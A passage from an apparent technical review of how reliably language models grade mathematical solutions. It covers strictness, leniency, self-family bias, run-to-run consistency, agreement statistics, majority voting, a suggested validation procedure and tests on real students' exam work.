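The comparison with prompting is also somewhat unequal, because the small network learned from thousands of labelled solutions, which a prompt cannot do. The researchers also made the final choice of layers using ProcessBench's GSM8K problems, and for Qwen3-8B they set the strength separately for easier and harder problems, so gains on new material may be smaller. The method needs access to a model's internals, and the judges had between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading closed models.

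In a structured prompt, a section headed "step-by-step evaluation" doesn't ensure that the judge checks the steps. Qwen3-8B was going through the solution paragraph by paragraph when it wrongly approved x + 44. Making the judge write its own result for a calculation before it comments on the student's might help, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

### Harder proofs and much lower scores

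Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, built the harder benchmark from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of those solutions. The experts graded strictly, marking a step wrong even if it only carried forward an earlier error or relied on a result that the solution hadn't properly justified.

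GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 69.7 for locating the first error, compared with 52.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 2.5, although it scores 58.0 on ProcessBench. The published percentages are consistent with 42 correct solutions and 158 flawed ones, which would mean that Llama found the first error in two of the flawed solutions.

Most weak judges fail by approving almost everything. The scores for labelling individual steps imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only 14% of wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues read some of the mistaken approvals by an open model, Seed-OSS-36B. In one, the solution proved a general claim for only a single value, and in another it left out a case. Longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120B, whose step-labelling score rose from 61.5 to 74.6 when its reasoning effort went from low to high.

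The benchmark also offers one of the few direct tests of how the output format affects strictness. One prompt asked only for the number of the first wrong step. The other asked for a yes-or-no label on every step, and a program then found the first "no". The counts below follow from the published scores:

| Judge | Correct solutions passed, of 42 (number only → every step) | First errors located, of 158 (number only → every step) |
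|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 → 41 | 41 → 38 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 |
| Kimi K2 | 33 → 40 | 31 → 21 |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a capable judge inspect each one more closely. That fits GPT-5, which passed more correct solutions and located more errors. Most judges, though, mainly became more lenient. Across all 23 judges, the average share of correct solutions passed rose from 77% to 90%, while the share of errors located went from 29% to 28%. A prompt that asks for the first incorrect step may lead a judge to assume there is one, even if it allows −1. Some apparent rejections could also be answers the scoring program couldn't read.

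Labelling every step is therefore a reasonable way to reduce false rejections, but it does not stop a judge from missing errors. Seed-OSS-36B and Kimi K2 each located about a third fewer errors with the labels than without them.

Nobody seems to have published Hard2Verify scores for the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent results are in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models available in July on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Experts had marked each proof valid or invalid and explained why. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the judge's reasons also matched the experts'.

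| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

These proofs are harder to judge than a random sample because Kong and colleagues picked ones on which a judge model had given conflicting judgments. The rates therefore don't apply to ordinary homework, but they show that models of similar strength can differ greatly in strictness under the same conditions.

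GPT-5.5 was the strictest of the four judges. Kong and colleagues examined 95 of its false rejections and attributed 94 to excessive severity, often over a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. When it rejected invalid proofs, its reasons differed from the experts' about a quarter of the time. A judge that returned only a verdict would get full credit for those rejections, so the written analysis is worth keeping even if it doesn't improve the verdict.

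Kong and colleagues found with their own trained judge that strictness also depends on the training examples. When they added expert-labelled proofs, most of them flawed, the judge's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 79.8% on invalid proofs but fell from 66.1% to 56.8% on valid ones. Adding about 1,200 repaired, correct proofs raised accuracy on valid proofs to 81.4% and left accuracy on invalid ones at 77.0%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

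### Solving and judging

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether a model can reliably assess the reasoning behind an answer when it can't tell if the answer is right.

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to a math problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. A linear model predicted a judge's accuracy from how well the judge and the two solvers did on the same set of problems. For the four largest judges, it explained 85% to 93% of the variation in accuracy.

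That is weaker evidence for the link than it sounds, because much of the result probably comes from the solvers. When both solvers are good, both solutions are usually right, and the large judges recognised that situation more than 95% of the time. The result doesn't show how much the judge's own ability contributes.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated these factors using 2,347 math problems and 15 models that served as both solvers and judges. Judges were more likely to accept correct solutions when the problem was easy, and they found errors by strong solvers harder to catch than errors by weak ones. A judge's own solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where judging improved steadily with it. On easy problems it made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. The study defined a correct solution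 by its final answer, so a judge that rightly rejected flawed reasoning could be marked wrong if the answer was correct.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that better solvers are mainly stricter judges. On 31 doctoral-level problems, a model's solving score had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its success at rejecting invalid proofs, −0.49 with its acceptance of valid proofs, and only 0.21 with its balanced F1. These correlations come from 11 model configurations, but they are a good reason not to choose a judge by its competition results alone. GPT-5.5 rarely left its own proofs incomplete or cited earlier steps wrongly, yet it overlooked such flaws in other models' proofs.

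Pandit and colleagues found that when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own steps, they usually labelled a larger share correctly than they had got right when solving. A judge that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were right, so the finding shows that the models caught some of their own errors, but it doesn't show that judging is easy.

None of these experiments varied the sections of the judge's report. A structured prompt can direct the judge to particular parts of a solution, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks, such as a theorem. Reference solutions and marking schemes are a more plausible remedy, and they helped on problems the judge had failed to solve.

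### Mistakes the judge would make itself

A judge is also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from the same model or one from the same family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including GSM8K and harder problems from the AIME competition. The more closely a solver's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Better solvers were especially prone to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family.

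They measure the cost by asking how much accuracy improves when a system keeps only the answers that the judge accepts:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a judge grades a hypothetical set of 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and accepts 57 of the correct ones. If it also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong answers, about 83% of the accepted answers are correct, up from 60% of the full set. If it accepts 32 of the wrong answers, the share rises only to 64%, although the judge accepts just as many correct answers.

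A shared blind spot explains this at least as well as a model's preference for its own work. A model that has learned a false mathematical identity will use it in its own solution and approve it in another's. Lu and colleagues also found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. When a model checks its work while solving, the errors that remain are the ones its checking missed.

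On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each caught a smaller share of errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's. It is therefore difficult to tell whether Gemini missed errors in its own work because of self-preference or because those errors were hard to see.

The judges that Lu and colleagues tested all reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, so free-form analysis evidently doesn't remove the problem. Lu and colleagues didn't test fixed sections. They advise using a judge from a different model family, which is easy to do when a model wrote the solutions but irrelevant when students did.

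### Right answers and unfamiliar methods

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of judges. A judge with this bias ignores broken reasoning because the result is correct. One example is the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. On hard problems, where flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer, this bias could make judges miss many errors.

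In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested how a right final answer influences a judge, using simple linear equations so that a program could check every step exactly. Some solutions contained a mistake that led to a wrong answer, while others contained a mistake but still ended with the right answer, without justification. The judge filled in three fields: whether the final answer was right, whether the whole solution was valid, and the number of the first wrong step.

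A right final answer made surprisingly little difference to whether judges rejected a flawed solution. On solutions by the usual method, GPT-OSS 20B rejected 98.1% of the flawed ones with a wrong answer and 98.3% of those with a right one. The difference was similarly small for Qwen3-14B. It was larger for a version of GPT-OSS 20B trained on explanations that Gemini had refined. On solutions with unusual steps, this version rejected 79.4% of the flawed ones when the answer was wrong but only 56.7% when it was right.

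Unfamiliar methods caused much more trouble. To solve 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, a student might first double both sides, which is unnecessary but valid. Judges that had accepted nearly all valid solutions by the usual method now rejected most of them:

| Judge | Valid solutions rejected, usual method | Valid solutions rejected, unusual method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
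| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

GPT-OSS 20B rejected about 72% of the flawed solutions with unusual steps and a slightly higher share of the valid ones, so its verdicts on the reasoning were no better than guesses here. The equations are artificial and the judges fairly small, so a larger model might well handle such steps. Still, a teacher whose students use odd but valid methods should include some of their work in any trial.

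Giving each of the three judgments its own field did not stop them from influencing each other. Whether x = −6 satisfies the equation does not depend on the student's steps, yet on flawed solutions with a right answer, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on the answer field fell from 96.7% to 67.8% when the steps were unusual. Mazdarani and Toxtli did not test a single field for comparison, so separate fields may still have helped somewhat.

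The fields can contradict each other. When Mazdarani and Toxtli took a majority vote over seven runs for each field, GPT-OSS 20B marked no step as wrong in 95.8% of the valid but unusual solutions, yet it marked only 18.6% of the same solutions as valid overall. A grading program that stores both fields should check that they agree.

### Style and labels

Stephan and colleagues also looked at pairs in which exactly one solution was correct. Judges' accuracy was sometimes close to 100% when the stronger solver had written the correct solution, but often below 20% when the weaker solver had. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. But problems that the stronger solver gets wrong may also be too hard for the judge, which would produce the same pattern even if style had no influence.

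They then tried to predict the judges' verdicts from word choice or from patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Their programs were right 70% to 75% of the time, which they take as a sign that judges largely ignore the reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because wording can reveal how hard a problem is, and solutions to easy problems are usually correct. So even if a judge checked the mathematics carefully, its verdicts would be somewhat predictable from these clues.

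Experiments that change only the presentation are more convincing, though the available ones aren't about mathematics. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), harmless padding had a much larger effect on the small Qwen3-1.7B (a bias score of 0.55) than on stronger MiniMax models (about 0.13). One of the strong judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

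*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o favoured responses labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950. Its verdicts shifted by 16% on one dataset, compared with 4% for a Gemini model. The experiment also measures how often the judge's explanation mentions the label, because readers can't detect the label's influence if the explanation omits it. The experiment doesn't show that fixed output sections reduce this effect. It is easier to remove names, dates and claims of expertise from the solution before the judge sees it.

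## Repeated grading and how consistency is measured

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt and solution stay the same. The most familiar cause is sampling. A model normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so two identical requests should produce identical reports. On commercial services the reports sometimes still differ, even when the user pins the judge to one version of the model.

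Rounding is probably part of the reason. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the standard 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds. In some models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones. The provider may also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari names batch size, sub-network selection and hardware differences as likely causes but could not test them from outside the service.

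The changes in probability are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but a long analysis contains many near-ties.

### Ten runs at temperature 0

Ayyagari measured how much variation remains with a pinned version and temperature 0. Four judges graded the answers of ten models to three sets of chat questions, ten times each. In two of the sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge decides whether a model's answer beats a fixed reference answer. The main measure is the flip rate, which is the share of all pairs of runs in which the verdicts differ. For an item graded R times with a rejections and R − a acceptances:

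flip rate = a(R − a) / (R(R − 1)/2)

The flip rate of a judge is the average over all items.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. This disagreement rate was similar for all four judges (34% to 40%), so they differed mainly in how many comparisons received inconsistent verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports average flip rates near 14% for two small OpenAI models at temperature 1, where sampling adds variation. Many questions again had no flips.

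None of this material is mathematics, and the exact rates depend on the setup. Ayyagari didn't switch off caching, which lets a provider return a stored response instead of running the model again. The true rates may be higher as a result, and Haiku's consistency could partly reflect caching. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget available.

Current judges still grade long, complicated work inconsistently. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two judges each graded 52 research submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. The overall grade depends on many rubric items, so it can change when a judge scores a single item differently. Similarly, if one bad step is enough to fail a proof, the grade can change when a judge assesses a single step differently.

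### Small differences between prompts

Run-to-run variation mostly averages out over a large benchmark. With Gemini as the judge, the top five models were the same in every run. Even so, Ayyagari could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs of models in the Arena-Hard ranking, or four of the nine in the AlpacaEval 2 ranking. Averaging the ten runs for each item, which removes most of the judge's variation, left both counts unchanged. The remaining uncertainty came mainly from the limited number of questions in each benchmark.

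A comparison of two grading prompts has the same limit. Suppose a grader marks the same 200 solutions with each prompt. Only prompt A gives the correct verdict on 18 of them, and only prompt B does on 12. Prompt A leads by three percentage points, but the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the 95% interval is roughly −2 to +8. Regrading the same 200 solutions would make each prompt's score more stable, but it wouldn't show how the prompts would perform on other solutions.

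Running each prompt only once adds a second source of error. Grayzel had the open model GPT-OSS-120B grade the same 200 olympiad proofs four times with one prompt, and its agreement with the human pass/fail decisions ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. Comparing single runs could therefore show a difference of 4.6 points between two identical prompts. The service Grayzel used sends each request to one of several hosting companies, which may have contributed to the variation. Of the three open models used as graders, Gemma varied least and ran almost entirely on one host, while DeepSeek varied most and ran on ten.

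Those 200 proofs also cover only 30 problems, and proofs of the same problem tend to share difficulties. Grayzel therefore repeated the comparisons by resampling whole problems, which usually gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

An average can stay the same while individual students' results change. When Grayzel raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort, ten of the 200 pass/fail decisions changed, but agreement stayed at 84.0%.

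### Flip rate and kappa on ten solutions

The next table shows invented verdicts on ten solutions, of which experts consider eight correct.

| Solution | Experts | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Correct | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | 0 |
| 8 | Correct | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept | 4/10 |
| 9 | Flawed | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | 6/10 |
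| 10 | Flawed | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | 0 |

The average flip rate is (0.4 + 0.6)/10, or 10%, so two runs agree on 90% of the solutions on average. The judge looks fairly consistent, although it misses both flawed solutions in three out of five runs.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own rate of acceptance:

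kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In run 1, the judge agrees with the experts on nine of the ten solutions. It accepts 90% of the solutions and the experts accept 80%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.62. In run 2, the judge accepts every solution. It agrees with the experts on 80% of them, but chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is zero. In run 3, it agrees with the experts on 70%, and kappa is −0.15.

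Kappa can also compare two runs with each other. Runs 1 and 3 agree on eight of ten solutions, and each rejects one that the other accepts. Chance agreement is 0.82, so their kappa is −0.11.

Raw agreement flatters a lenient judge whenever most solutions are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions but rejects only half of the flawed ones:

| Share of solutions that are correct | The judge's raw agreement | Raw agreement from accepting everything | The judge's kappa |
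|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 90% | 0.46 |
| 98% | 94.1% | 98% | 0.23 |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. Its raw agreement rises by more than 20 points only because the solutions get easier to classify, and in the last row it does worse than a program that accepts every solution without reading it. When most solutions are flawed, a judge can get high agreement by rejecting everything. On Grayzel's 200 proofs, rejecting everything would give 71.5% agreement and a kappa of zero, compared with 87.5% and 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B's best run.

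Kappa also depends on the mix, as the last row shows. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, use balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the accuracies on the two classes. It is 72.5% in every row of the table. Balanced accuracy still hides the judge's leniency, so the two accuracies should appear separately.

### What majority voting can fix

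Voting helps when the judge is right in most runs and its mistakes are independent. Consider three hypothetical judges that each catch 70% of flawed solutions in a single run:

| How the misses are distributed | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flawed solution has a 70% chance of detection | 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| The judge always catches 70% of them and never the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
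| It always catches half and has a 40% chance on the rest | 70% | 68% | 66% | 63% |

In the second row, every run makes the same mistakes, so adding votes doesn't correct them. In the third row, the judge sometimes finds the harder errors, but the majority outvotes those runs. Peng and colleagues observed both effects when judges checked research reports and coding work against rubrics. Voting moved accuracy toward 100% on items that a single run usually got right, but on items it usually got wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine.

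The invented table of ten solutions gives a similar result. A majority vote over the five runs accepts all ten, which removes the false rejection of solution 8 but also accepts solution 9, which two runs had correctly rejected.

Something close to this happened on the olympiad-level benchmark Hard2Verify, where *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* uses voting as a baseline for its VerifySteer method. The judge was Qwen3-8B with thinking on:

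| Votes | Flawed solutions, first error located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 18.8% | 92.1% |

Eight votes removed more than half of the false rejections but located almost no additional errors. FARE-20B, the judge fine-tuned for this work, also accepted more correct solutions (76.2% to 87.3%), while its rate of located errors barely changed (28.5% to 28.3%). This is probably because these judges reject correct solutions for reasons that vary from run to run but miss most hard errors nearly every time.

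The way a program counts votes may contribute. Because each verdict is a step number, runs that reject the solution can split their votes among different steps. If eight runs return −1 (no error) three times, step 4 twice, step 6 twice and step 9 once, −1 is the most frequent answer even though five runs reject the solution. A program could avoid this by first counting acceptances against rejections and then choosing the step.

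Voting over four runs helped Qwen3-8B find errors on the easier ProcessBench problems. Its accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 58.5% to 63.3% for grade-school problems and from 66.8% to 69.5% for MATH problems, and its accuracy on correct solutions rose slightly. Voting can add detections when the judge already finds an error in more than half of its runs, which is more common on easy problems.

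A 2025 experiment shows that repeated grading can have little benefit on routine work. Three OpenAI models graded 18,000 worked solutions to 20 college algebra questions, once and then ten times each. Six older language models, not students, had written the solutions. The graders were given the correct answer to each question and only had to decide whether the response matched it. People had also graded all the responses by hand.

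| Judge | Agreement, one grading | Agreement, most frequent of ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.64% | 91.93% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.42% | 94.47% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 92.26% | 93.07% |

Much of the remaining error seems to be shared across repeated gradings. On one question, the human graders accepted about 151 of the 900 responses, while GPT-4o accepted about 399 with one grading and 406 by majority vote. The majority vote cost ten times as much and did not bring the count closer to the human graders'. Reading a few of the roughly 250 extra acceptances would probably be more informative.

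For the same reason, voting does not remove a constant leniency in awarding points. Ospanov and colleagues compared a single grading of their edited olympiad solutions with the most frequent grade from 16 runs. Voting lowered Kimi-K2.5's average excess by only 0.09 points and raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's by 0.03. They used a temperature of 0.1, which allowed little variation between runs. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), two separate gradings of 15 university exams correlated at 0.96, and both were more generous than the human grader.

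### Other voting rules and other judges

A grader can also pass a solution only if every run accepts it. Grayzel tried this with three runs of each open judge. Agreement rose from an average of 85.1% to 88.8% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 81.0% to 84.9% for Gemma, both of which tended to pass too many proofs. Majority voting gave 84.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 82.4% for Gemma. For DeepSeek, which was already strict, majority voting did slightly better than requiring unanimity.

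Requiring a unanimous pass from three different judges mostly trades one error for another: fewer flawed proofs pass, but more correct ones fail. Across all 1,000 proofs, it raised precision from 74.4% to 85.5% but lowered recall from 91.2% to 77.7%. This is more suitable for selecting training data, where losing good proofs is acceptable, than for teaching, where students would fail for correct work.

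Votes from different models are less independent than they look. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 for a panel of ten, so the panel is worth about 3.5 votes. The correlation among the most accurate judges was 0.56, and ten of those would be worth only 1.7 votes. The best panels mixed leading closed models with open ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The numbers may differ for mathematics, but ten matching verdicts are still weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

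### Coefficients that describe the solutions

Some researchers evaluate judges with reliability coefficients from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. These coefficients are convenient because they need no expert labels and only one grading of each solution. However, Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that they can reflect the set of solutions more than the judge.

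The best known of the three is KR-20. For a marking scheme of K yes-or-no items, it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

where pⱼ is the share of solutions that get credit for item j and s² is the variance of the total scores. It is high when solutions that earn one item also tend to earn the others. A class with some excellent students and some who are lost will produce widely spread totals and a high KR-20. A class of similar students will produce a low one, even if the same judge grades both equally well.

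Zhu tested this on 210 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist, and built the answers from known parts, so the right verdict on every item was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced readable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the items. The next table compares the model with a perfect grader on the same answers, with a pass mark of five items where one applies.

| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Perfect grader |
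|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index Φ(λ) | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of correct pass/fail decisions | 0.928 | 1.000 |

Only the last row correctly distinguishes the two graders. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much they vary by chance. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would get the same pass or fail result with a different sample of possible checklist items. Both are legitimate ways to evaluate an exam, but neither measures whether the judge was right.

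In simulations with Haiku's error rate held fixed, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 only by making the answers more varied in quality. Mistakes can also raise the coefficient. Haiku's tended to occur together in the same answers, which made those answers look consistently good and pushed KR-20 above the value of about 0.470 that randomly scattered errors at the same rates would have given. The experiment covers one judge on a task closer to recognising sentences than checking proofs, but the argument rests on the formulas and applies equally to a mathematical marking scheme.

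The error rates against known labels were far more informative. Haiku gave credit for 10.4% of the missing items and withheld it for 0.1% of the items present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a teacher would know which lines to rewrite. Zhu recommends reporting these rates, the spread of the scores, and the value of any coefficient when computed on the expert labels.

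Repeated runs of one prompt can't show how much the verdicts depend on the prompt's wording. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.979 on difficult comparisons (1 is perfect), yet changed its verdict 36.7% of the time when the two answers swapped places. To measure the effect of wording, Zhu proposes having the judge grade the same solutions with several paraphrases of the instructions. This works even for a judge whose verdicts never vary between runs. Three paraphrases give only a rough estimate, since the resulting coefficient ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in simulated studies of such a judge.

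### A validation procedure

Anyone who wants to rely on a grading prompt can test it in a similar way. The sample sizes are a reasonable minimum for a pass/fail decision.

1. **Collect about 200 solutions** from the material the judge will grade, spread over as many problems as possible. Include at least 60 flawed ones and some valid but unusual methods. If the judge misses none of 60 errors, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. Use a separate set to develop the prompt. Grayzel noticed that unanimous voting looked best on one set of proofs, predicted that it would win on 600 new ones, and found a tie.
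2. **Have two experts label every solution independently**, without seeing the judge's output. They should record the verdict and the first wrong step, then settle disagreements by rereading the solution. Report their agreement before the discussion. Peng and colleagues' two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.81.
3. **Fix and record the configuration**, including the model version, temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and hosting company. Switch off caching.
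4. **Grade each solution five times.** Ayyagari recommends at least this many. Report the flip rate and the share of solutions on which the verdict ever changed. Five identical verdicts don't prove stability, since a judge could give the opposite verdict more than 40% of the time and still produce such a streak occasionally.
5. **Report false acceptances and false rejections separately**, for a single run and for whatever voting rule will be in use. Give the accuracy of the step number as a third figure. Compute the intervals by resampling whole problems.
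6. **Repeat the test with at least three rewordings** that keep the same criteria, and more if the budget allows. If the error rates move by more than they do between runs of one wording, the choice of wording is affecting the grades.
7. **Count unreadable verdicts as a separate outcome**, then calculate accuracy with and without them. In Zhu's test, 30 of the 210 responses were unreadable, and two of the 15 questions lost all their answers. Accuracy at the pass mark of five was 92.8% on the readable responses and 79.5% with the others counted as errors.
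8. **Send unstable and unreadable cases to a person**, along with a random sample of the unanimous ones. Only that sample can reveal the mistakes that the judge makes every time. Run the whole test again when the model version changes, because the old error rates belong to the old judge.

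## Grading real students' work

Researchers have tested judges and grading prompts mostly on solutions written by language models, so the results may not carry over to students' work. *RealMath-Eval* (June 2026), the most direct comparison so far, found that judges did considerably worse on students' work than on models' answers to the same problems.

### The same problems, answered by students and by models

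The researchers took 14 problems on trigonometry, sequences, derivatives and conic sections from high-school exams held in September and October 2025. They chose 16 student responses to each, 224 in all. They then prompted small open models such as Qwen3-8B and Mistral Nemo to answer as a high-school student, producing a matching set of 224 solutions. Experts scored both sets in the same way.

Each judge received the problem, the response and a reference answer with cumulative points. In the reference answer, everything up to a line marked "3 points" is worth three points in total. The paper calls its prompt "Reason-then-Score", but the required report starts with the overall score, followed by the explanation. This order may matter little for a model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons before it responds.

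| Judge | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by 2 or more points, students | Off by 2 or more points, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

To provide a human baseline, a second evaluator regraded 50 of the student responses without seeing the original scores. The two graders gave the same score to 82.0% of these responses and never differed by two points or more. The mean squared error between their scores was 0.18, which is consistent with a one-point difference on each of the other nine responses. Gemini's mean squared error on the students' work was 2.96.

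Human graders don't always agree this well. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts gave the same grade to only 32.3% of 65 undergraduate answers. The better judges' grades correlated with the reconciled human grades at least as well as the two experts' grades did with each other. The 82.0% is probably due in large part to a detailed marking scheme and to graders who knew how it was applied in the exam.

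### Finding an error and deciding what it costs

The researchers sorted the 64 student responses on which Gemini 3 Pro's grade was off by two points or more according to the cause of the error. A model proposed a cause for each, and people corrected the labels.

| Cause of the disagreement | Responses |
|---|---|
| Credit for work that followed a calculation or copying error | 26 |
| A gap in the logic, such as a missing case, that the judge treated lightly | 20 |
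| Skipped steps or missing definitions that the judge excused | 18 |
| A valid alternative method that one side failed to recognise | 0 |

The labelling prompt described the first three causes as cases where a strict expert disagreed with a lenient judge. The counts are therefore better evidence of which kinds of points were disputed than of how often the judge was too generous.

In one trigonometry problem worth 14 points, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x. Gemini classified this as a major error but still gave the response 11 points, mostly for correct work on the wrong function, while the experts gave it 2. In another response, the student checked that the first three terms of a sequence were in geometric progression, treated this as a proof for all terms, and later lost a term from a sum. Gemini identified both flaws but took off only one point for the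 missing proof, and it gave the response 10 points where the experts gave 5.

In both cases the judge had found the mistakes but misjudged how many points they should lose. A third student chose the right conditions for a triangle and got the right area, but never showed how the side lengths followed. Gemini wrote that citing the law of cosines "implies this step was performed" and gave full marks. The experts, who scored only what the student had written, gave 9 out of 14.

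The prompt encourages some of this generosity by instructing the judge to focus on understanding rather than formatting and by including no rule for carried-forward errors. Eleven points for the trigonometry response would not be absurd in an exam that gives credit for correct work after an error.

*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025) describes a student at ETH Zurich who made a sign error and then worked correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant gave two points, crediting the later work. GPT-5 gave only one, because it marked the next rubric item wrong as well as the error itself. According to the paper, GPT-5 was generally unable to award points for correct work that followed from an error. A grading prompt should therefore state what such work is worth, because graders treat it differently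 when they have no instructions.

### Prompts that did not help

*RealMath-Eval* also tests three changes to the prompt, with Gemini 3 Pro grading the students' responses:

| Prompt | Exact match | Off by 2 or more points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| Follow-through first | 36.6% | 33.9% |
| Verification first | 35.3% | 34.8% |
| Voting among several runs | 38.8% | 31.2% |

The verification prompt is close to a standard structured prompt in that the judge has to check the derivation step by step, identify the first error and write out its analysis before the score. With this prompt, Gemini was off by two points or more on about 78 responses instead of 64. Some of that increase may be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

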